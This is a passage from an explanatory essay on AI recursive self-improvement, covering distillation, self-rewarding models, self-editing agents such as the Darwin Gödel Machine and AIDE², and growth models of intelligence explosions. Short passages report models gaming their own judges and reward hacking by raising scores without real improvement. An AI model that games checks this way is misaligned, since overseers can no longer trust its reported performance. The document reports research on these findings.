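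This was a feedback loop that sped itself up, but it started from optimisers that could barely learn, so much of the acceleration came from catching up with rules that people had already written. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) reports that learned optimisers could still fail when run for longer than in their own training, and that flaws like this kept them from wide use. Even with a perfect optimiser, people would still have had to choose the data and design the network.

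### Models that teach other models

In distillation, a large model's answers become training data for a smaller one. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their large network made 67 mistakes on 10,000 handwritten digits, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network learned to match the probabilities the large one gave to every possible digit (for example, a high probability that an image is a 2 and a small one that it is a 7), it made 74.

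The student in this example almost matched its teacher but did not surpass it. A model can improve by training on its own output if something filters that output. In *STaR* (2022), Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning for each question, and trained it only on reasoning that reached the correct answer. When it failed, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. The model then scored 72.5 per cent on a test of common sense, compared with 60 per cent after training on the answers alone, and almost matched a model thirty times its size.

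Distillation has since become a standard way to pass on reasoning skills. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to help produce about 800,000 training examples for smaller models. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's examples.

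AI feedback can also replace human ratings of a model's answers. Companies train chat models partly by asking people which of two answers is better, then rewarding the model for answers like the preferred ones. In *RLAIF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues had a language model make these comparisons instead. Human readers preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of an earlier version 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a model trained on human ratings. People still wrote the judging model's instructions on what makes a summary good.

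When a model judges its own answers, training can improve both its answers and its judging. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Over three versions, their model's win rate against a much stronger model rose from 9.9 to 20.4 per cent, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7 to 81.7 per cent. Each version was therefore a slightly better judge of the answers used to train the next.

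A model can also learn to pass a judge's checks without getting better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model's own judge passed 72 per cent of its answers at first and 94 per cent later, while the share that was correct stayed at 20 per cent. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same mistakes.

### Chips and algorithms

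AI can also make training cheaper by improving the hardware and software that models run on. Google's AlphaChip places the larger circuit blocks on a chip, using a list of the blocks and the connections between them. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Other researchers disputed the results after finding that conventional software did as well or better, and Google replied that they had not trained AlphaChip properly. Google trains its models on its own AI chips. In 2024 it reported that AlphaChip's layouts for one generation of these chips used 3.2 per cent less wire than its engineers' layouts, and 6.2 per cent less two generations later.

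Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), an operation that takes up most of the computation in a neural network. The textbook way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49. In 2022 AlphaTensor found a method that uses 47, but it works only in a special arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so it doesn't help train models. DeepMind also used AlphaTensor to find methods suited to particular chips, and some of these multiplied large matrices 10 to 20 per cent faster than the usual methods.

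AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, is more general. Engineers supply a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the program, and AlphaEvolve includes the best versions in the instructions for later proposals. AlphaEvolve sped up one of the routines used to train Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The routine had therefore accounted for only about a twentieth of the total. Gemini had helped to shorten the training of its own successors, but Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each round of improvement took months.

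### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs and editing files. The code around the model, often called its scaffolding, controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it tries again. Because this code is ordinary software, an agent that can program can also edit its own scaffolding.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of such agents. In each round it picks one, diagnoses a failure from the agent's past attempts at coding tasks, and has the agent change its own code, but not the language model inside it. The new agent joins the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent at the start. On a second test, covering several programming languages, the score rose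 from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the main advance here is that the system keeps a modified agent, which takes part in the next round of improvement. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, emphasise that the agent does only part of the work, since a separate diagnosis guides each change and an evaluation determines whether the result is kept. People wrote the rules for both the diagnosis and the evaluation.

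The Darwin Gödel Machine scores agents on how well they solve coding problems and assumes that a better programmer will also be better at improving its own code. Chen and colleagues, however, cite evidence that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do.

Other agents take on whole research projects. The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI and its academic partners released in 2024, comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes papers for less than $15 each. In 2025, reviewers for a workshop at a major conference considered three papers by a later version and scored one high enough for acceptance. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) cites studies in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage narrowed once people carried out the ideas.

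Srikanth and colleagues built AIDE², in which one research agent tries to improve another. The inner agent receives a program and a fixed budget, and tries to raise the program's score on tasks such as training a model. The outer agent studies the results and rewrites the inner agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions do better on data the agent has not seen. In eight days without human help, AIDE² kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the inner agent's average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

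Seven successful rewrites are weaker evidence than they seem, because some proposals can be accepted by luck. Chen and colleagues calculate how many would be accepted if none were better than the original and the scores differed only by chance. Counting the original's score as the first, the second score has a one in two chance of being the best so far, the third one in three, and so on. With 99 proposals, a system would accept 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2 of them on average. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four proposals.

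Four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection provide better evidence. The final agent from the eight-day run matched or beat the engineers' agent on all of them, including one that involved improving a weather-forecasting program, a type of problem new to AIDE². The final agent also did less reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent on a separate set of tasks, although AIDE² had not selected for this.

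### Does one round make the next one easier?

All these systems produced something better, if only slightly, but a better product isn't necessarily better at producing its successor. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) proposes testing for "recursive gain", which a system shows if it helps build a successor that is better at the next step. The successor must either need less work for a similar improvement or improve more on the same budget. Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue from one generation to the next, which is stricter than the broad sense of RSI.

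Suppose an agent spends 100 hours of computing time improving its own code and raises its score by 5 points. The new version passes the test if it can gain another 5 points in less than 100 hours, or more than 5 points in the same time. Its higher score isn't enough to pass, and neither is reaching a fixed target sooner, because the new version starts closer to the target.

Tracking the score over several rounds also can't show whether the method of improvement is getting better, because the system it works on is changing too. Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that both score zero, one easy to improve and one hard. Any method would gain 0.8 on the easy one and 0.1 on the hard one. If an early method was tried on the hard system and a later method on the easy one, the later method would look eight times as good. A swap test solves this by giving the old and new methods identical copies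 of one system and the same budget.

**AIDE² has not shown a recursive gain.** In the eight-day run, an agent built by engineers did all the rewriting. The inner agent got better at research, but it never had the job of improving itself. Srikanth and colleagues then gave that job to the best agent from the first half of the run and compared it with the engineers' agent, using three runs of 50 steps for each, all starting from the same inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The new agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, against about 40 for the other, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. A larger experiment might find a recursive gain, but they say it would be too expensive to run.

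**MetaRSI improved its own improvement method once.** In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that can change a model's training data, scaffolding and weights. It can also rewrite the policy it uses to choose which of these to change next. The model being improved makes all the proposals and scheduling decisions. The first round raised a fairly small open model's average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points. They then made two copies of the improved model. The original improvement method raised one copy's score by a further 4.9 points, and the rewritten method raised the other's by 7.2 with the same budget.

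This is a recursive gain by Sunehag's definition, although the budget did not include the computation spent on rewriting the method. Improvement did not accelerate, however. With the rewritten methods, the gain per round fell from 7.2 points in the second round to 1.4 in the fifth, while with the original method it fell from 4.9 to 0.7. Rewriting the method delayed the slowdown by about one round.

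Six leading models went through a simpler version of the process, which could not change their weights. Over three rounds, their average score rose from 80.0 to 87.3, then to 90.1 and 91.3. Gains have to shrink as scores approach 100, but these shrank faster than that alone would explain. The first round removed 36 per cent of the remaining failures, the second 22 and the third 12. Tan and colleagues argue that a system working only on itself is "a *closed amplifier*", which can make better use of what the model already knows but can't add new knowledge. That has to come from outside sources such as experiments, documents or human experts.

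Few other studies have run a proper swap test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claimed to have improved the method of improvement, but only four compared the old and new methods from the same starting point with the same budget. MetaRSI is one of the four. In another of the four, the same model did the work, judged it and optimised the system. The model's judgments showed gains, but these did not appear on two benchmarks that software could score.

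A third study introduced STOP, which asks a language model to improve a program whose job is to improve other programs. The improved program was better at this when it used GPT-4, but not when it used the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Whether a loop passes the test can therefore depend on how capable its model is, and a system's freedom to edit its own method is little evidence that it will pass. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) likewise distinguishes building an effective improver from making its rules editable.

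### Is it still glorified search?

AIDE² proposes changes, tests them automatically and keeps those that raise a score, which is very close to what Narayanan calls "glorified hyperparameter search". In the same keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, he argues that AI remains much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify. He therefore thinks near-term RSI could greatly improve models' speed and efficiency, but doubts that it would do the same for creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly.

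The range of existing systems supports his point about verification. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops in 22 fields. In 53 of them, success meant passing a test, matching a known answer, doing well in a simulation or reproducing a published result. All 33 loops added to the count in August 2026 relied on tests, known answers or simulations. Fields such as history and philosophy had none, even though models contain a lot of knowledge about them.

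"Hyperparameter search" is a less accurate description of what these systems propose. Zoph and Le gave their program a menu of 64 combinations for each layer of a network, made up of four filter heights, four filter widths and four possible numbers of filters. AIDE² made changes that an engineer could have made but that no engineer had listed as options. It devised a way to keep several lines of research going at once, and it replaced the full record of past attempts with short summaries, which made the instructions to the model about fifty times shorter on some benchmarks. It also repaired a scoring program that crashed whenever a single test case failed.

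Most of the history in this section fits Drexler's picture of many specialised tools, each making some part of research easier. None of the tools had to be generally intelligent, and people connected them. But Drexler also observes that coordinating the tools is itself a task that AI can take over. Research agents have begun to do this, although people still decide what counts as an improvement. The agents choose what to try, write and run the code, and decide what to do next, all of which Zoph and Le had to do themselves or specify in advance.

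How much this matters depends partly on whether one counts human or machine work. Sunehag recommends measuring the two separately, because one can fall while the other rises. Suppose improving a model takes 400 hours of researchers' time and 4,000 hours of computing time. If the team can supply 40 research hours and 1,000 computing hours a day, the research takes ten days and the computing four, so the project takes at least ten.

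Now suppose that agents take over most of the research but run more experiments than people would have, so that the same improvement needs 80 hours of researchers' time and 6,000 hours of computing time. The researchers need two days and the computers six. If they can work in parallel, the project takes six days instead of ten, although it uses 50% more computing time. If agents did the remaining 80 hours of work too, the project would be no faster, because the computers would still need six days.

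## When a feedback loop makes progress speed up

A feedback loop speeds up progress only if the help each improvement gives to the next outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. That difficulty grows because people and programs tend to find the easiest improvements first. MetaRSI rewrote its own improvement method, but its gains still shrank from one round to the next. People have used machine tools to cut parts for better machine tools since the nineteenth century, also without runaway progress.

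Economists weigh help against difficulty with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 as part of a theory of long-run growth. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

- *A* is the level of technology already reached. For chips it could be the number of transistors that fit on one, and for AI it could be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training computation it takes to reach a given level of capability.
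- d*A*/d*t* is the pace of new ideas, or how much *A* rises in a given time.
- *L* is research labour.
- λ (lambda) is the percentage by which the pace rises when research labour grows by 1 per cent. It is normally below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate and obstruct one another. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, which economists call "fishing out".

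If research labour stays fixed, only *A* can change the pace of improvement. The exponent 1 − β is then the loop strength, which is the total elasticity of that pace with respect to the level already reached, with outside inputs held fixed.

If β is 0.5, the loop strength is 0.5. When the technology doubles, new ideas arrive 41 per cent faster, since 2 to the power 0.5 is about 1.41. But the level of technology is now twice as high, so the percentage growth rate drops to 1.41/2, or about 71 per cent of what it was. To keep the growth rate constant, the pace of improvement would have to double whenever the technology doubles, which requires a loop strength of exactly 1.

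Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate, *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). With *L* fixed, this rate falls as *A* rises if β is positive, stays constant if β is zero, and rises if β is negative. So growth slows when loop strength is below 1, continues as a steady exponential at 1, and accelerates without outside help above 1.

Each doubling must add twice as much as the one before. At strength 0.5, the pace after a doubling is 1.41 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 2/1.41, or 1.41, times as long. At strength 1.5, the pace is 2.83 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 2/2.83, or 0.71, times as long.

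| | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 75 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

A fading loop can last for centuries and produce enormous gains even though its growth rate keeps falling. For example, a technology with a loop strength of 0.5 still becomes a thousand times better in 75 years, and each improvement helps with the next.

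At strength 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.707 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the first takes 12 months, the total is 12 + 8.5 + 6 + 4.2 + … = 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, at which point the equation makes the level of technology infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Hardly anyone expects a real technology to reach one, because some limit that the equation leaves out would slow progress first.

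Close to the threshold, the regimes are hard to tell apart early on. The first two doublings take 24.9 months at strength 0.9 and 23.2 months at 1.1, a difference too small to detect in any realistic measurement. But ten doublings would take about 14 years at 0.9 and seven and a half years at 1.1.

### Loops add up, and they can weaken

Most technologies affect their own progress through several routes. Cunningham and colleagues show that, when only the technology itself accumulates over time, the routes can be combined by multiplying the elasticities along each one and adding the results. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in machine tools directly raises the pace of further improvement by 0.6 per cent. It also raises toolmakers' sales by 0.5 per cent, and each 1 per cent of extra sales raises the pace by 0.4 per cent through larger research budgets. The route through sales adds 0.5 × 0.4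 = 0.2, so the loop strength is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

This loop would fade if nothing else changed. If a new route added 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and growth would begin to accelerate, even though none of the old routes had become stronger. A long history of fading is therefore good evidence about the routes that existed at the time, but weaker evidence about a technology that gains a new one, as AI might by doing researchers' work.

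Loop strength can also fall. Suppose that training a model involves two steps costing £50 million each, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Halving the cost of that step reduces the total from £100 million to £75 million. Another halving brings it to £62.5 million, and a third to about £56 million. The total can't go below £50 million, however strong the loop around that step is.

Part of the process may also be near its limit. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that a routine already running at 50 per cent efficiency can only double. They expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the parts AI has not improved. These resemble the "storms" that Hanson saw in the history of tools, but this explanation of why they end does not depend on the size of the team.

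### Why Moore's law needed ever more researchers

Computer chips seem to contradict this, because they improved at a steady exponential rate for decades. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. If loop strength for chips was below 1, something outside the loop must have kept the growth rate up.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research productivity had fallen sharply across a range of industries, products and firms, while research effort had risen substantially. They treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, so that a pay rise would not count as extra research. They then divided the technology's growth rate by that number to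 get research productivity.

For chips, keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The data run from 1971 to 2014, long enough for about 21 doublings at the two-year pace. On average, each doubling needed about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before.

The Jones equation turns this into an estimate of loop strength. For growth to stay steady, extra labour must cancel the effect of fishing out, so *L*^λ must rise as fast as *A*^β. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace (a λ of 1), then adding 14 per cent more researchers for each doubling of density implies that β was about 0.2 and loop strength was about 0.8.

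With that strength and no growth in the number of researchers after 1971, chip density would have doubled about ten times by 2014, making chips about a thousand times denser. They actually became about three million times denser. If researchers duplicated much of each other's work, the extra researchers contributed less and the shortfall would have been smaller.

The figure of 0.8 already includes the help engineers got from better computers, since they used them throughout the period. Even with that help, the industry had to keep hiring to maintain the same percentage rate of improvement.

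The US economy as a whole is a less favourable case than chips. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. At 2 per cent growth, income per person doubles in about 35 years, and research effort would have to grow more than sixfold in that time. If income per person is used as the measure of technology in the Jones equation, these figures imply a loop strength below zero, which means that as technology advances, the same research effort produces fewer new ideas in absolute terms. In Jones's theory, a growing population supplies the extra researchers.

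The exact numbers are uncertain for two reasons. First, people who join a growing field may be less productive than those already in it. If so, effective research rose by less than spending suggests, and the difficulty of finding new ideas has increased by less too. Second, Bloom and colleagues could study only technologies whose research they could count. They wanted to include the falling price of light, for example, but gave up because it depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things, that they could not see how to combine into one series. Neither problem seems large enough to account for an 18-fold rise.

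### Estimates for software

Software is closer to AI research than chips or crops are, and it can improve without new factories. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fits the Jones equation to several kinds of software, allowing for random ups and downs in progress, and estimates the ratio λ/β, called *r*. In the long run, *r* is the percentage growth in technology that each 1 per cent of growth in research effort can sustain.

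The ratio *r* has a threshold of 1, but it is a different quantity from loop strength. If better software also increased research effort in proportion, for instance by doing the research itself, the loop would gain a route of strength λ. Its total strength would be 1 − β + λ, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, that is, whenever *r* is above 1. Without that route, any positive β keeps the loop below the threshold, however large *r* is. Cunningham and colleagues can therefore report that historical estimates for software and AI algorithms fall short of self-sustaining acceleration unless extra loops exist, while other researchers use similar estimates to argue that an explosion is plausible.

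By the same measure, Moore's law has an *r* of about 5. If denser chips had supplied researchers in proportion, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about engineers who run on their own chips, the industry would have been far above the threshold. The software estimates are mostly lower, and very uncertain:

| Kind of software | What it does | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Plays chess | 0.825 |
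| Computer vision | Interprets images | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Learns by trial and error | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Finds the best plan within fixed limits | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. For computer vision, with a λ of 1 and software that does its own research, the low end of the range would give a loop strength of about 0.8, and each doubling would take 16 per cent longer than the last. The high end would give a loop strength of about 1.6, and each doubling would take a third less time than the last. The data are therefore consistent with both a loop that fades and one that runs away within a few years.

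Researchers do not know what to count as research effort, so more careful statistics would not remove this uncertainty. For a chess program, research effort could mean the few people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. In a young field, the small group can grow much faster than the large one, which changes the estimate. Counting people also misses the growing amount of computation they use for experiments.

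Progress is easier to measure in chess, where Erdil and colleagues could track how much the computation that Stockfish, an open-source chess program, needed to play at a given level fell between 2013 and 2024. But Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, and it is hard to say how much of that jump was due to research on chess.

Erdil and colleagues also found that, in many cases, no measure of research effort explained the data significantly better than assuming that effort made no difference. Since research effort obviously matters, this result shows how little we can learn about an elasticity from a short, noisy record.

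Later work has not narrowed the range much. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They put a lot of probability on an *r* above 1, but their estimates fell on both sides of 1, and they describe their measures of research and progress as very imperfect. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that returns to software research could be high enough for AI progress to accelerate once AI does the research. Davidson and Houlden (2025) developed that argument with a more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

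These studies share data and authors, so they provide less confirmation than the same number of independent studies would. Davidson and Houlden say that both their paper and the one by Eth and Davidson draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu, who also worked on the study with Erdil and Ho. Ho also co-wrote the 2025 article. Much of the case that software could cross the threshold therefore rests on a small set of data that a few people have analysed in similar ways. The data are enough to treat an accelerating loop as a serious possibility, but not to make a confident forecast in either direction.

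### How long it takes to go round the loop

The Jones equation assumes that each improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. In the example with a strength of 1.5, the twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours. A company that needs months to train a model could not use one doubling to achieve the next that quickly.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time needed to go round the loop once. If this time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the technology's level can't become infinite by any particular date, however large the gains become.

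A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord discusses, the researchers are AIs running on the computers they are making faster. Each doubling of computer speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the others take one year, six months, three months and so on, and the infinite series takes four years in total.

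If successive rounds of improvement take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time grows without limit. Ord points out that a singularity would then be impossible, even if the gain per round grew extremely fast. If the rounds shorten quickly enough for their total time to stay finite, a singularity is possible even when each round adds the same amount as the last, or a little less, as long as the total gain grows without limit.

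Doubling time can hide whether a loop has shorter rounds or larger gains per round. A loop that doubles its output in a one-month round has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in a two-month round. If the gain per round keeps growing, doubling time can fall towards zero while every round still takes two months. A forecaster who saw doublings arriving ever faster could wrongly conclude that a singularity was coming.

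The table shows the effect of a delay on a technology that starts at 1. The middle column uses the loop strength of 1.5 from the earlier example. The last column uses the same equation, but with the pace updated only every three months, as if each new model had to finish training before it could help.

| Month | Strength 1, no delay | Strength 1.5, no delay | Strength 1.5, three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
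| 12 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 4 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 36 | 8 | 68 | 15 |
| 42 | 11 | Infinite since month 41 | 40 |
| 60 | 32 | – | 380,000 |

Three-month rounds prevent a singularity, but growth is still rapid. The technology falls behind the version with no delay, yet it still overtakes the steady exponential in the second year and can later overtake faster exponentials. Nearly all the outcomes that would matter to people living through this growth therefore remain possible without a singularity.

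The last column depends on single training runs that deliver larger and larger gains. The final run multiplies the level about twentyfold, which would look like a jump. It is doubtful that one training run could ever achieve so much, and the equation doesn't cover that question.

### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

Even without a delay, growth can be faster than any exponential and still never reach infinity. The standard equation doesn't cover this case because it keeps loop strength the same at every level of technology. Ord gives the example of a technology whose pace is proportional to *A* × log *A*. Its loop strength is always above 1 but approaches 1 as *A* grows.

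A simple series behaves in much the same way. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 12/2, the third 12/3, and so on. Compare it with a constant strength of 1.5:

| Doubling | Slowly weakening loop | Constant strength of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 8.5 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 4.2 months |
| 5 | 2.4 months | 3 months |
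| 6 | 2 months | 2.1 months |
| 7 | 1.7 months | 1.5 months |

The weakening loop completes its first six doublings about six months sooner than the other loop, so it looks more explosive early on. But its doubling times add up to infinity, so it never reaches a singularity. The other loop reaches one in month 41, by which time the weakening loop has completed 16 doublings and grown to about 65,000 times its starting level.

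Ord concludes that measuring a loop over a limited range can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the loop's behaviour outside that range. A measured loop strength above 1 is still evidence that progress is accelerating at that point, but it is much weaker evidence about how long the acceleration will last. To estimate that, it would help to know whether the strength is rising or falling and how much further the generation time can shrink.

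The strength of a feedback loop also depends on how technology is measured. Chess ratings are logarithms of an underlying measure of playing strength, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially on the underlying measure. The same games therefore give a loop strength of 0 on the rating scale and 1 on the underlying measure. Economists can often settle on a natural unit, such as transistors per chip, but AI capability has no agreed unit, so anyone who claims that AI's loop is above the threshold needs to specify the measure.

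Singularities depend less on this choice, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But Ord gives an example in which one measure goes to infinity while another stays finite. If a machine stops failing, the average time it runs between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability only reaches 100 per cent. Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, but the system might still lack other abilities, such as creativity.

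### What this means for training runs that take months

AI companies run several feedback loops at once, at very different speeds. Ord estimates that redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, designing a better way to train one takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fast loops can't replace the slow ones, because a fixed model that keeps rewriting the software around it will probably run out of useful changes. Further progress then requires a new model, or eventually new chips.

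AI could shorten the slower loops by making training more efficient. Suppose each new model is 20 per cent better than the last. With one model a year, progress is 20 per cent a year. With one every six months it is 44 per cent, and with one every three months it is 107 per cent. The growth rate rises as long as the time between models keeps shrinking. If three months is the shortest gap a company can manage, the growth rate stops rising at 107 per cent a year, even if AI is doing all the work.

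Ord considers it quite plausible that progress would start at the speed human researchers can sustain, accelerate as AI shortens the loop, continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and then level off as the technology approached some limit. During the acceleration, progress would look just like an explosion. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

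A minimum generation time would not keep progress at a manageable speed. If AI made research ten times as fast and then stopped speeding it up, companies would still make as much progress each year as they used to make in a decade.

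## What changes when AI does the research itself

Better machine tools and better chips could lead to better successors only through the work of human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly. The chip industry's research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7 per cent a year. New engineers took more than twenty years to raise and educate, and they thought no faster than earlier engineers.

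The strongest case for a break with history is that AI removes this limit. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow, and better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write a company's research labour as

*L* = *H* + *A* × *K*/*c*

Here *H* is the number of human researchers, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the computing power available to run AI researchers, and *c* is the effective computation each one needs. If *A* doubles, so does the number of AI researchers, even with no new chips or human hires.

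When AI does the research, the feedback loop gains a second path. Better algorithms produce more AI labour or more capable AI, which speeds up the discovery of new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of this path to that of the first, in which existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. If 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capable AI speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent, the second path has a strength of 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8). If the first path has a strength of 0.7, the total is 1.1.

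The new path also gets stronger as AI does more of the work. The table shows this for a company with 1,000 human researchers and, at first, enough computing power to run 500 AI researchers that can do anything a person can. It assumes that the old loop has a strength of 0.5 and that doubling research labour doubles the pace of discovery.

| Algorithm quality | AI researchers | AI share of labour | Total loop strength |
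|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 33% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 67% | 1.17 |
| 8 | 4,000 | 80% | 1.30 |
| 64 | 32,000 | 97% | 1.47 |

In the first row, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises total labour by a third of 1 per cent, because AI supplies only a third of it. The loop reaches the threshold in the second row, when all 1,000 people are still employed and doing half the research. So if AI can do every part of the job, acceleration can begin long before people leave the work.

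### Why Good's explosion doesn't have to follow

I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, but even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements could shrink each time. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent better than the original, the next 5 per cent better than that, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine surpasses its designer, yet none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the original.

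Progress can also slow down when AI does all the research. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes the next one twice as hard to find (a β of 1 in the Jones equation), and that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of discovery by only 41 per cent because they get in one another's way (a λ of 0.5). Each doubling of efficiency then provides twice as many AI researchers, but this offsets only part of the extra difficulty, so the next doubling takes 2/1.41, or 1.41, times as long. The loop strength in this case is 0.5.

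A loop that fades can still produce large gains. If this company went overnight from 1,000 human researchers to the equivalent of 100,000, its research would at first go ten times as fast. If efficiency had been doubling every year, growth would take about 31 months to fall back to its old rate. Efficiency would rise a hundredfold in that time, compared with about sixfold at the old rate. Good's word is too strong, but a loop strength below 1 doesn't mean that full automation would be a minor event.

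### Is the last human task a real threshold?

AI has taken over some research tasks before others, and the slow tasks that remain can delay the whole project. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and each task has to wait for the one before. If AI makes 80 per cent of the work instant, the project still takes 20 days. Under what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the share of the work that remains. The project can therefore go at most 5 times as fast if AI makes 80 per cent of the work instant, 20 times at 95 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent.

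AI's share of the work isn't instant in reality, so the speed-up also depends on how fast the AI is:

| Share of work AI does | AI 10 times as fast as people | 100 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |

If AI is ten times as fast as people, automating the last 1 per cent of the work raises the overall speed-up from 9.2 times to 10, a barely noticeable change. If AI is a thousand times as fast, the same step raises it from 91 times to 1,000. Automating the last human task therefore continues a gradual speed-up when AI is moderately fast, but the faster AI gets, the more that task holds research back until it is automated.

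The work left to people matters even more to the feedback loop. Suppose that people still do 1 per cent of the work, and that AI gets faster in proportion to the quality of its algorithms. When AI is ten times as fast as people, its tasks take up 91 per cent of a project's time, so making it 1 per cent faster speeds up research by about 0.91 per cent. With the same assumptions as in the table of AI researchers, the loop strength is 0.5 + 0.91 = 1.41. At a hundred times human speed, AI's tasks take up half of the project's time, and the strength falls to 1. At a thousand times, it is 0.59. Progress accelerates, levels off and then slows because people still do that 1 per cent. If AI did it too, the strength would stay at 1.5.

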